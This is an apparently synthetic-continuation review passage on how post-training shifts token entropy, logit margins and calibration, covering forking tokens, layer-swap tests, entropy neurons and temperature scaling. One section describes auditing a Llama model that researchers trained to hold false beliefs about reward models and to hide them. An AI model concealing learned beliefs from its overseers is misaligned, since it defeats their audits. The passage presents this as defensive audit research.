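The "low-entropy" 80% of positions can include some where the model is uncertain. For example, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61 nats, which is below the threshold of 0.672 nats measured for Qwen3-8B.

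The size of the gain is also uncertain. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B scored 55.8% after ordinary DAPO and 63.5% after DAPO on only the forking tokens. In Meng and colleagues' separate run of ordinary DAPO on the same base model, accuracy stayed at about 57% to 60% from step 80 to step 180 and then climbed above 70%. Part of the reported advantage could therefore come from when the runs stopped. Few groups can check this, because Meng and colleagues' run needed over 140,000 GPU hours to reach about step 500.

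*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports that a method which strengthened learning on high-entropy tokens often failed to prevent entropy collapse because it magnified changes in entropy. But Wang, Yu and colleagues found that training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy kept entropy higher than training on all tokens, so the effect of focusing on these tokens may depend on the rest of the training setup.

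Wang, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with DAPO and compared its checkpoints on the same text. At the end of training, 86.7% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy were also in the base model's top 20%. Entropy changed mostly at positions where it was already high and stayed nearly constant elsewhere.

Predictions can still change when entropy stays the same, because two tokens can swap probabilities. If their probabilities go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.05 and 0.95, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.49, far above the threshold of 0.1 that Meng and colleagues used to count a position as changed.

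Meng and colleagues found that the positions DAPO changed strongly included many where the base model had low entropy, so training had overridden fairly confident predictions. Near-certain predictions rarely flipped. If the base model gives one token more than 99% probability, any replacement must have started below 1%, and such replacements made up only about 5% of the changed positions.

With SimpleRL, the changed positions were mostly ones where the base model had been uncertain. The two recipes differ in more than their clipping, so Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, varying only the upper clipping bound, ε_high. With ε_high at 0.2, training changed fewer positions, mostly uncertain ones, and left them with low entropy. With ε_high at 0.28, it changed more positions, including more of the confident ones, and left them with higher entropy. The claim that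 RLVR acts mainly on high-entropy tokens therefore fits conservative recipes well, but is less accurate when a higher upper bound lets unlikely tokens gain more probability.

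## Tracing margin changes to layers and to the training data

A change in logit margin appears at a model's output but can originate in any layer. Researchers trace it to particular layers by combining parts of the base model with parts of the post-trained one. They can also use changes in the logits to infer what the training data contained.

The language models discussed here are stacks of layers, usually a few dozen. At each position in the text, each layer receives a list of numbers called the hidden state, adds its contribution and passes the result on. After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the hidden state, and an output matrix turns it into one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

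### Combining layers from two models

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) cuts a base model and its trained descendant at the same layer and recombines the parts. The early layers (U) and the late layers (L) can each come from the base model (B) or the descendant (D), which gives four combinations.

Zhou compares them at a flip. Both models continue the same prompt by greedy decoding until they choose different tokens. The target margin Y(U, L) is then the logit of the descendant's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. The descendant's late layers have one effect after the base model's early layers and another after their own:

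Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

The interaction is the difference between these two differences, C = Δ_D − Δ_B. The table shows a calculation with invented margins.

| | Base late layers | Trained late layers | Effect of trained late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Trained early layers | −1 | +3 | +4 |

The interaction is 4 − 1 = +3. Training raised the margin by 5 logits, from −2 to +3. The trained late layers alone add 1 logit, the trained early layers alone add another, and the remaining 3 appear only when both halves come from the trained model.

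Zhou interprets a positive interaction, C, to mean that the late layers depend on the early ones. But the formula is symmetric, so C also measures how much more the trained early layers achieve when the late layers are trained too. A positive C therefore shows that the two halves work better together, but not which one relies on the other.

### How much the halves depend on each other

In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers produced a large margin change even without the early layers they were trained with. Zhou split the model at layer 19 of 32 and tested it on mathematics prompts. The late layers raised the target margin by 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers, which multiplies the probability of the trained model's token relative to the base model's token by about 31. They raised it by 3.28 logits when they followed OpenMath2's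 own early layers. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, was −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

Zhou then tested seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on a common set of 1,400 prompts, which mixed factual questions, reasoning, formatting, conversation and safety.

| Descendant | Interaction (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
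| Tulu after SFT | +0.46 | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 | +1.27 to +1.51 |
| Meta's Instruct model | +1.57 | +1.45 to +1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 | +1.56 to +1.74 |
| Tulu after DPO | +1.73 | +1.64 to +1.83 |
| Tulu, final | +2.20 | +2.09 to +2.32 |

OpenMath2's interaction is clearly negative here, so the near-zero result holds only for mathematics prompts. The three Tulu rows are successive stages of one pipeline, and the interaction grows at each stage. But each stage has its own first flips with the base model, so the compared tokens change along with the model. Zhou doesn't attribute the increases to SFT, DPO or RLVR.

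Further training doesn't automatically produce an interaction. Zhou continued pretraining the same base model on either code or biomedical text. Both versions improved at predicting new text from their field, but their interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and +0.018. The biomedical version's interaction reached +0.28 on biomedical prompts, so the result depends on the prompts as well as the training.

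The interaction was also positive in all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Zhou tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the trained late layers raised the target margin by 0.76 logits when they followed base early layers and by 2.44 when they followed trained early layers. They made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases with base early layers and in 51% with trained ones.

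### The same answers, requested in words or in code

Released models differ in their data, training method and length of training, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models that differed in only one respect. Every model learned to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and the answer written backwards. For one model in each pair, the prompts named the format in ordinary words, while for the other they used an arbitrary code, such as "DAX". The problems, answers, training settings and number of updates were identical.

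Both versions used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. But the interaction was 5.56 logits higher with codes than with words in Qwen3-4B, and 4.18 higher in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou repeated the training three times for each model, and the difference was positive every time, ranging from 2.1 to 9.5.

Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers may already detect a request for JSON, so the late layers can learn to use an existing signal. The base model has no learned meaning for "DAX", so the late layers may depend on the trained early layers to interpret it first.

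The experiment shows that codes raised the interaction but did not always make it positive. The interaction was negative in all three Llama models trained with words and in two of the three trained with codes.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison token. The target margin in this experiment compares the first token of the right answer with the token that the base model ranks highest among the others. Zhou at first chose the comparison token separately for each version's prompt, and the two versions had the same one in only 2 of 468 cases. Zhou then switched to a shared comparison token. Using only the logit of the right token, the difference was 4.13 in Llama and 2.15 in Qwen (95% interval for Qwen: 0.06 to 5.05). A single logit is a weaker measure than a margin, but the evidence for Qwen is still less secure than the figure of 5.56 suggests.

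### Does the chosen token affect the final answer?

Zhou tested whether these flips affect correctness on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At the first disagreement that involved a meaningful word or number, Zhou forced either the trained model's token or the base model's token. The trained model then finished the solution in both cases, and Zhou scored only the text after the forced token.

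Meta's Instruct model solved 74.9% of 1,120 problems with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. The final Tulu model solved 80.9% of 1,243 problems with its own token and 78.4% with the base model's, a gain of 2.5 points. The 95% intervals for both gains start at 0.5 points, so the effect is probably real but could be very small.

A gain of 2 or 3 points from a single token is plausible, because the swaps between base and RLVR models needed many tokens per answer to close the whole accuracy gap. But the trained model may also do worse after any token it wouldn't have chosen itself. Forcing its second choice instead of the base model's token would help separate these explanations.

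The test also doesn't use the hybrid models. It shows that the token chosen at a flip can affect the answer, but not that the early or late layers cause the effect.

### What hybrid models cannot show

In a hybrid model, which combines early layers from one checkpoint with late layers from another, the late layers may receive hidden states unlike any they received in training. If post-trained late layers have only a weak effect when they follow base early layers, the cause could therefore be this mismatch rather than the base model lacking a computation that the late layers need.

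Zhou tested for a simple form of incompatibility, in which both models represent the same information but one representation is rotated relative to the other. Correcting for such a rotation changed the average interaction only from 1.609 to 1.615. The interaction also stayed positive at every cut Zhou tried, from 40% of the way through the models to just before the last layer, although it shrank from 1.67 to 0.34. A global rotation or the choice of cut is therefore unlikely to explain the interaction. Subtler mismatches still could, but OpenMath2 shows that trained late layers can work well on a base model's hidden states.

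First flips aren't typical positions either, since the interaction was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. Zhou also found that the interaction persisted in an answer margin measured over fixed continuations of several tokens. But the hybrids never generated their own text, so the four-cell test can't predict how well a hybrid would answer a question. The test also locates a change only to one side of a cut or to the combination of both sides, so finding the specific mechanism requires other methods.

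### Entropy after each layer

Researchers can also trace entropy through the layers. They take the hidden state after each layer, convert it to logits as if that layer were the last, and compute the entropy of the resulting probabilities.

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) did this in Mistral-7B after fine-tuning it to rate conversations. They trained one version on ratings alone and the other on ratings and written explanations for them. They compared the two versions in 18 tests, covering six datasets and three qualities of a conversation, and scaled the differences so that the largest in each test was 1.

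The two versions had nearly the same entropy in the first 20 of the 32 layers. After that, the version trained with explanations had higher entropy, and the gap grew until layer 31, where it was largest in every test. At layer 32, the gap almost vanished, and in 16 of the 18 tests it reversed slightly. Shah and colleagues conclude that the version trained with explanations considers more possibilities before it settles on a confident answer.

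The readings don't establish this, because the output matrix is designed for the hidden state after the last layer. High entropy at layer 31 may only mean that the information is still in a form that the matrix decodes poorly. Some of the benefit of training on explanations also evidently doesn't require reasoning, since training on shuffled words from the explanations reduced rating errors compared with training on ratings alone, though coherent explanations reduced them further.

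Both versions had been fine-tuned, so the comparison shows the effect of adding explanations, not of fine-tuning. Taking the same measurements from a base model and its post-trained version on the same text would show at which layer their entropies start to differ.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons in the last layer change a model's entropy with little effect on which token it ranks first. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work. A neuron is a unit in a layer that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by an amount that depends on the text.

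Some directions of the hidden state have almost no effect on the logits because the output matrix maps them close to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional hidden state. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Their output makes the hidden state larger, so the final normalization step divides the whole state by a larger number. This shrinks the part that affects the logits, which moves the logits closer together.

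The effect resembles raising the sampling temperature. Entropy rises and the top-two margin shrinks, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalization scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it made the effect on loss much smaller, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including Llama 2 7B.

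Entropy neurons can make a model's mistakes less confident. When a text repeats an earlier sequence, a model tends to predict that the repetition will continue. The neurons raise entropy here, which reduces the loss when the prediction is wrong but increases it when the prediction is right.

Post-training could make a model more certain by weakening these neurons. The experiments above each used a single model at a time, so they don't test this. Zhou cites Du and colleagues (2025), who studied confidence as one of several properties that post-training may change.

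Entropy neurons are a poor explanation for changes in the top token, however post-training affects them, because they barely affect the ranking of tokens. RLVR, by contrast, changed the top token at most of the positions where Meng and colleagues found a strong shift.

However, rescaling could contribute to the interaction in the four-cell test. Suppose the trained late layers only double every margin. The base late layers' margins of −2 and −1 in the earlier table would become −4 and −2. The trained late layers' effects would then be −2 and −1, and the interaction would be +1, even though these layers had learned nothing about either token. But doubling the margins would also strengthen the base model's own choice when the early layers come from the base model. In the five instruction-tuned pairs, the trained late layers instead raised the target margin by 0.76 on average. They also changed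 the top token in about half of the cases, which rescaling alone can't do, so rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

### A different meaning of "entropy"

Some research uses "entropy" to mean the variety of a model's hidden states rather than next-token entropy. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, uses this sense when it describes "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking" phases of training.

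They ran 15,000 texts through each model and collected the last layer's hidden state at the final token of every text. They then calculated the share of the variation that lay along each independent direction. If direction i has share qᵢ, their measure is

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

RankMe is the exponential of an entropy, like the branching factor, but qᵢ is a direction's share of the variance, not a token's probability. RankMe is 2 if two directions split the variance evenly, and about 1.4 if one has 90% and the other 10%.

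In a Tulu model with 8 billion parameters, RankMe rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. Li and colleagues therefore call SFT and DPO entropy-seeking, although both stages usually lower token-level entropy. The two findings are compatible. If a model gives all its probability to one word after each prompt, its token-level entropy is zero, but it needs different hidden states if that word changes with the prompt. A model can also have nearly the same hidden state after every prompt and have high token-level entropy each time.

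The fall in RankMe during RLVR coincided with a narrower range of solutions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the RLVR model solved more than the DPO model within 16 attempts, but fewer within 256. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the change in hidden states may accompany the loss of variety without causing it.

### Inferring the training topic from the logits

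Fine-tuning on one subject can raise the logits of related tokens even in unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to find out what a model learned without seeing its training data. The method needs only the model's logits before and after fine-tuning.

In the extraction step, both models read the same ordinary web text. For each possible next token v after a text x, the method computes

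Δᵥ(x) = zᵥ(x) after fine-tuning − zᵥ(x) before fine-tuning

If one token's Δ is 2 higher than another's, the target margin between them has grown by 2 in the first token's favour. The method can detect changes too small to affect what the model writes. A token whose probability rises from one in 100 million to one in a million gains about 4.6 logits relative to the rest, but this change has practically no effect on entropy and none on the top-two margin.

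The aggregation step turns these differences into a list of tokens. The simpler version counts how often each token is among the 100 with the largest increases at a position. Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. Random increases tend to average out over these 30,000 positions, while a token connected to the training topic keeps reappearing.

The other version can separate several topics. It builds a table with a row for each position and a column for each token, keeping only the largest positive differences. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates this table as a combination of a few groups of tokens that tend to rise together. In a model trained on false facts about cake baking and Python comments, one group contained mostly baking words and another mostly words related to code. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalized fragments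 from the headings in the training documents. Unlike the simpler version, which uses only the ranking, this version uses the size of each difference, so adding a constant to every logit at a position could affect it.

The topic appears in unrelated text partly because the hidden states are similar. Tomihari's analysis of the last layer showed that promoting a token in one context during training can also promote it in others.

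Kocher and colleagues compared the simpler version of Diff Mining with Activation Difference Lens, a method that uses average differences in hidden states. They tested both on Qwen3 1.7B models trained on false facts about baking. For some models, they mixed in up to twice as much ordinary text to hide the topic. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture, and its token lists helped an AI agent describe the training topic more accurately.

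A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "AI" was among the tokens that increased most at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%.

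The choice of text affected what the method found. With multilingual text, it found words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and with mathematics problems, it found "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who uses only English web text could miss both beliefs.

The matches vary in strength. "Population" counted as a match for a belief about countries, but it appeared at 7.7% of positions, the same share as "for". With 52 beliefs on many subjects, some common nouns will fit one of them by chance. The tokens also indicate a subject but not what the model learned about it; the token "Kotlin" doesn't show that the belief concerns a penalty for one feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an early step in an audit, which suits it because an auditor can follow up a suspicious word by questioning the model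 directly.

### Detecting rewritten training prompts

Yin and colleagues try to infer only whether a particular training prompt was the original or a version rewritten by another language model. Developers often rewrite prompts to make them clearer. The answer stays the same, so any trace of the rewrite must come from how the changed prompt affected the way the model learned that answer.

The RePro method feeds the fine-tuned model a prompt and its reference answer. It records the likelihood of the answer's tokens, how often they are among the model's top choices, and the average top-two margin. It also records how much each measure changed from the base model. To learn what values rewritten prompts produce, the auditor fine-tunes a second copy of the base model on a known mixture of original and rewritten prompts. The auditor then trains a classifier on this copy's measurements and applies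 it to the model under investigation.

The researchers tested RePro on six models, using GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Given one rewritten and one original prompt chosen at random, RePro scored the rewritten one higher 62% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler score, based only on how much fine-tuning raised the answer's likelihood, did so 55% to 62% of the time. RePro performed about as well when different language models had rewritten the prompts for the two copies, so it doesn't seem to depend on one model's style of rewriting.

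The top-two margin adds only a little to the other measures. Removing it reduced the score from 69% to 66% on GSM8K and from 66% to 65% on HumanEval. Removing the comparison with the base model reduced it slightly more, by 4 points on GSM8K and 3 on HumanEval.

RePro can't settle whether a particular prompt was rewritten. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of original prompts, it finds only 13% to 22% of the rewritten ones. Its flags are more reliable when rewriting is common. If half of 2,000 prompts are rewritten, RePro would correctly flag 130 to 220 rewritten prompts and wrongly flag about 10 originals. If only 100 of 10,000 are rewritten, it would correctly flag 13 to 22 and wrongly flag about 99. The auditor also needs the base model, the reference answers and the model's top logits, which many commercial services don't provide.

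## What the changes say about confidence and correctness

Post-training usually lowers entropy, and people often describe the resulting model as more confident, which can mean three different things. Training can change one of them without changing the others. First, the model may concentrate its probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Entropy and the top-two margin measure this. Second, the model may give a high probability to the correct answer, which a researcher can check only with an answer key. Third, the model may be calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

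### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by probability, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that ECE depends on the choice of bins. A model can also bring ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, which doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), avoids this problem.

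Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so it measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, not whether they are accurate.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On the 50 easy ones, it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 and gets 45 right. On the 50 hard ones, it gives 0.6 and gets 30 right. Training then doubles every logit.

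| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer (easy, hard) | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.99, 0.69 |
| Average entropy (nats) | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.173 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average probability of the right answer | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Entropy falls by a third and the model becomes overconfident, although its answers don't change. The average probability of the right answer still rises, because the doubling raises it on the 75 questions the model gets right and lowers it on only the other 25. A rise in this average therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

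### Why a reward for correct answers doesn't calibrate a model

Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss, like SFT's, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the next token is A 70% of the time in contexts the model can't tell apart, giving A a probability of 0.7 minimizes the loss.

RLVR has a different optimum, where the model puts all its probability on the answer most likely to be right. If A is the right answer 70% of the time and the model samples it with probability p, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, even though the model would still be wrong on 30% of these questions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) therefore treats calibration as something developers have to train for separately.

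*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024 problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse because the model also gave its wrong answers confidence close to 1.

One remedy is to make the model state a confidence c with each answer and to reward it for accuracy there as well. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reward of one such method, RLCR, as

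R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability a, the average reward is highest at c = a, where it equals a². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it still gains from being right more often.

RLCR rewards the confidence number that the model writes. CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, instead takes confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens after the answer. If their target margin is m, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so a margin of 0 means 50% and a margin of 2.2 means 90%. Training can adjust this margin directly by gradient descent. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that accuracy and calibration improved together in mathematics and coding.

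### Base models against their post-trained versions

Post-training can damage calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) with showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback can do this by "collapsing" a model's output distribution. Few developers have published calibration measurements since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

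Independent researchers can still test models with public weights. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. It tests the tuned versions with a plain prompt and with the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant messages.

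| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base to tuned with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% to 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% to 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% to 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% to 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% to 74% |

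Every tuned model was more accurate and less well calibrated than its base model. On average, tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13, and the chat template added another 0.03. Each released model had gone through a full post-training pipeline, so the comparison can't show which stage worsened calibration.

The paper describes ECE and the Brier score as covering the probabilities of all four options, but its figures don't fit that description. At Gemma 3 4B's accuracy of 58%, a four-option Brier score can't exceed 0.36, yet the paper reports 0.42. The figures seem to measure error on the chosen answer only. If so, Gemma's ECE would be about the same as its error rate, which would mean the model was almost certain of every answer it gave.

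The pattern also holds for other models and datasets. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that models were overconfident on MMLU after instruction tuning, whatever data they were tuned on. The paper suggests that this is partly because the tuning data differs from the test questions.

Label smoothing reduces the problem by changing the training target. In ordinary SFT, the target probability for the given token is 1, so on a single example a wider margin always lowers the loss. Label smoothing reduces that target to 1 − ε and spreads ε over the other tokens. With ε = 0.1 and four options, the loss is lowest when the right option leads each of the others by log(0.9/0.033), or about 3.3 logits, and a wider margin raises the loss. In the MMLU tests, smoothing lowered calibration error with almost no drop in accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual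 Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same result for every combination of model and dataset tested.

### Answers presented as the model's own

The tuned models' confidence in an answer also depends on whether it appears in the assistant's message or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested this by showing the models a question with one proposed answer in either position. They measured confidence as the probability of the token "true", as a stated percentage, and as a choice on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

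On average, confidence was 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The gap also appeared in school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and open-ended questions. In GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the gap was 8, 11 and 22 points.

The researchers call this "ownership bias", but the MMLU test presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including at least three that the model would not have picked. The bias therefore comes from the answer's place in the conversation and doesn't depend on the model having worked the answer out. The prompt wording may also contribute, since the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

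The paper recommends moving an answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence, which reduced ECE. But because only one of the four options is right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the assistant's message, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's. When confidence is this far above what it should be, lowering it improves calibration even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC would be a better test of whether moving the answer improves the model's judgement.

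Base models are also poorly calibrated when they have to state their confidence. The expected calibration error of their stated percentages ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, although the probabilities of their answers were fairly well calibrated. The claim that base models are calibrated therefore applies to their token probabilities but not to the confidence they state.

### Calibration over meanings

For free-form answers, the probability of one exact wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence in a fact. Researchers therefore group sampled answers by meaning, as Liu did to measure variety, and use the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. If 14 of 20 answers name Canberra in some form, the confidence is 70%.

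*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, are well calibrated in this sense when they answer directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Nobody trained them for this. The paper's explanation is that a model can be calibrated over meanings if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely each answer is.

Post-training is one of two things that can break this calibration. It reduces the variety of a model's answers, so the share of answers in the largest group can grow without any gain in accuracy. The paper examined post-training in a Mistral-7B base model and in versions of it after SFT and after DPO.

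Reasoning before answering made base models underconfident. A model that hasn't yet worked through a problem can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Suppose that, for each question in a set, the most common answer appears in 40% of the samples and the rest are scattered over many other answers. The most common answer could be right on 70% of the questions even though the model's confidence in it is only 40%. Post-training usually produces the opposite error, so the claim that post-trained models are overconfident and base models are calibrated is true only for some ways of answering.

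*Mapping from Meaning* tested whether rephrasing a question changes Llama 2's answers. It split the variance of the answers into variance within each phrasing and variance between phrasings. Variance between phrasings was a larger share of the total in the chat model than in the base model, and the paper concludes that the chat model is more sensitive to wording.

But this share can also grow because answers to each phrasing have become more alike. If the variance between phrasings stays at 0.05 while the variance within each phrasing falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the share rises from 25% to 50%, although wording has no more influence than before. This may be why the result seems to conflict with that of Samanta and colleagues, who found that SFT made a model's choices depend less on how its reply began. The results may also differ because one study changed the question and the other changed the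 start of the answer.

### What temperature can repair

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct overconfidence. After training, the researcher chooses the temperature T that minimizes the average −log p of the right answers on a set of test questions. In the example with 100 questions, T = 2 exactly reverses the doubling and returns ECE to zero. Accuracy stays the same for any T because dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

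For the same reason, adjusting the temperature can't reverse a change in ranking. In the three-token example from the start, swapping two logits put Sydney ahead of Canberra. A higher temperature lowers Sydney's probability, but Sydney remains the most likely token, and no temperature gives Canberra a probability above one third.

A single temperature also fails if training has sharpened predictions more in some subjects than in others. If training doubles the logits on mathematics questions but leaves those on history questions unchanged, T = 2 corrects the confidence in mathematics but lowers a well-calibrated 90% in history to 75%.

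*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) measures this dependence on subject matter in four preference-tuned models. It tests them on multiple-choice questions after fitting T on either similar questions or Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions.

| Model | ECE without scaling | T fitted on Alpaca | T fitted on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
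| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

(The last column comes from a separate test with 2,000 questions instead of 3,000.)

The low errors in the last column suggest that much of the miscalibration on these questions came from a fairly even sharpening of the models' probabilities. A temperature fitted on other data made calibration worse in two of the four models, so a temperature that works well for one kind of question may not work for another.

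Jin, Wang and colleagues propose a training method, CALM, that raises entropy while keeping the ordinary training loss low. With Alpaca as the training data, CALM lowered Llama's ECE to 0.105 but also reduced its accuracy by 2.4 points. It lowered Mistral's ECE to 0.082, but accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, a large drop for the improvement in calibration. When the fitting data matched the test data, plain temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM in all four models.

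Label smoothing gave good results on multiple-choice questions but did much worse when the researchers applied it to free-form answers and tested on a different dataset than they had trained on. Its calibration error over the meanings of answers ranged from 0.30 to 1.0, while the untreated models stayed below 0.15.

### Entropy, margin and the right answer together

Most studies of calibration don't report entropy or margins. But in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) tracked entropy, the top-two margin and the probability of the right answer through the same fine-tuning. They trained seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects, with a single digit from 1 to 4 as the target, then tested them on 100 questions in each of six other languages.

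Their definitions of entropy and margin differ from the usual ones. They rescale the probabilities of the four digits to add up to one and compute entropy in bits over those four alone. Their margin, which runs from 0 to 1, is a difference between two probabilities, not two logits. The table gives the changes after fine-tuning, with entropy converted to nats (one bit is 0.69 nats).

| Model and language | Entropy (nats) | Margin (probability) | Probability of right answer | Accuracy (points) |
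|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, average | −0.24 | +0.28 | +0.29 | +33.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, average | −0.44 | +0.24 | +0.23 | +22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Amharic | +0.12 | +0.01 | +0.12 | +22 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average | −0.13 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Amharic | +0.73 | −0.43 | +0.01 | +5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Maltese | +0.55 | −0.34 | +0.02 | +7 |

In the GPT-OSS models, the distributions became sharper after fine-tuning and the right answer ranked first much more often. Haj Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to learning the format of the task, because letting the models reason before answering, without fine-tuning, helped by a similar amount (41.0 and 22.8 points). In GPT-OSS-120B, the gains were also about as large in French and Korean as in languages related to Arabic. In GPT-OSS-20B, the gains in French and Korean were smaller, but the model answered about 80% of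 those questions correctly before fine-tuning.

Qwen3-8B-Base resembles the example of doubled logits. Entropy fell and the probability of the right answer rose by 0.05, but accuracy hardly changed. Most of the change looks like sharpening of choices the model had already made. Haj Ahmed and colleagues use a rise in the probability of the right answer to identify sharpening toward correct answers, but they also need accuracy, because this row shows that the probability can rise while accuracy stays nearly the same.

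The paper states that GPT-OSS-120B's entropy fell in every language, but its figures show a rise in Amharic. Accuracy in Amharic still improved from 30% to 52%. A model can therefore learn to rank the right option first more often without becoming more certain on average, and a study that tracked only entropy would have missed this gain.

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, entropy rises sharply while the probability of the right answer barely changes. This can happen because a flatter distribution lowers the probability of the right answer on questions where it was high and raises it where it was low. With accuracy near 40% or 50%, these effects can roughly cancel. The accuracy gains of 5 and 7 points could be due to chance, given that there were only 100 questions.

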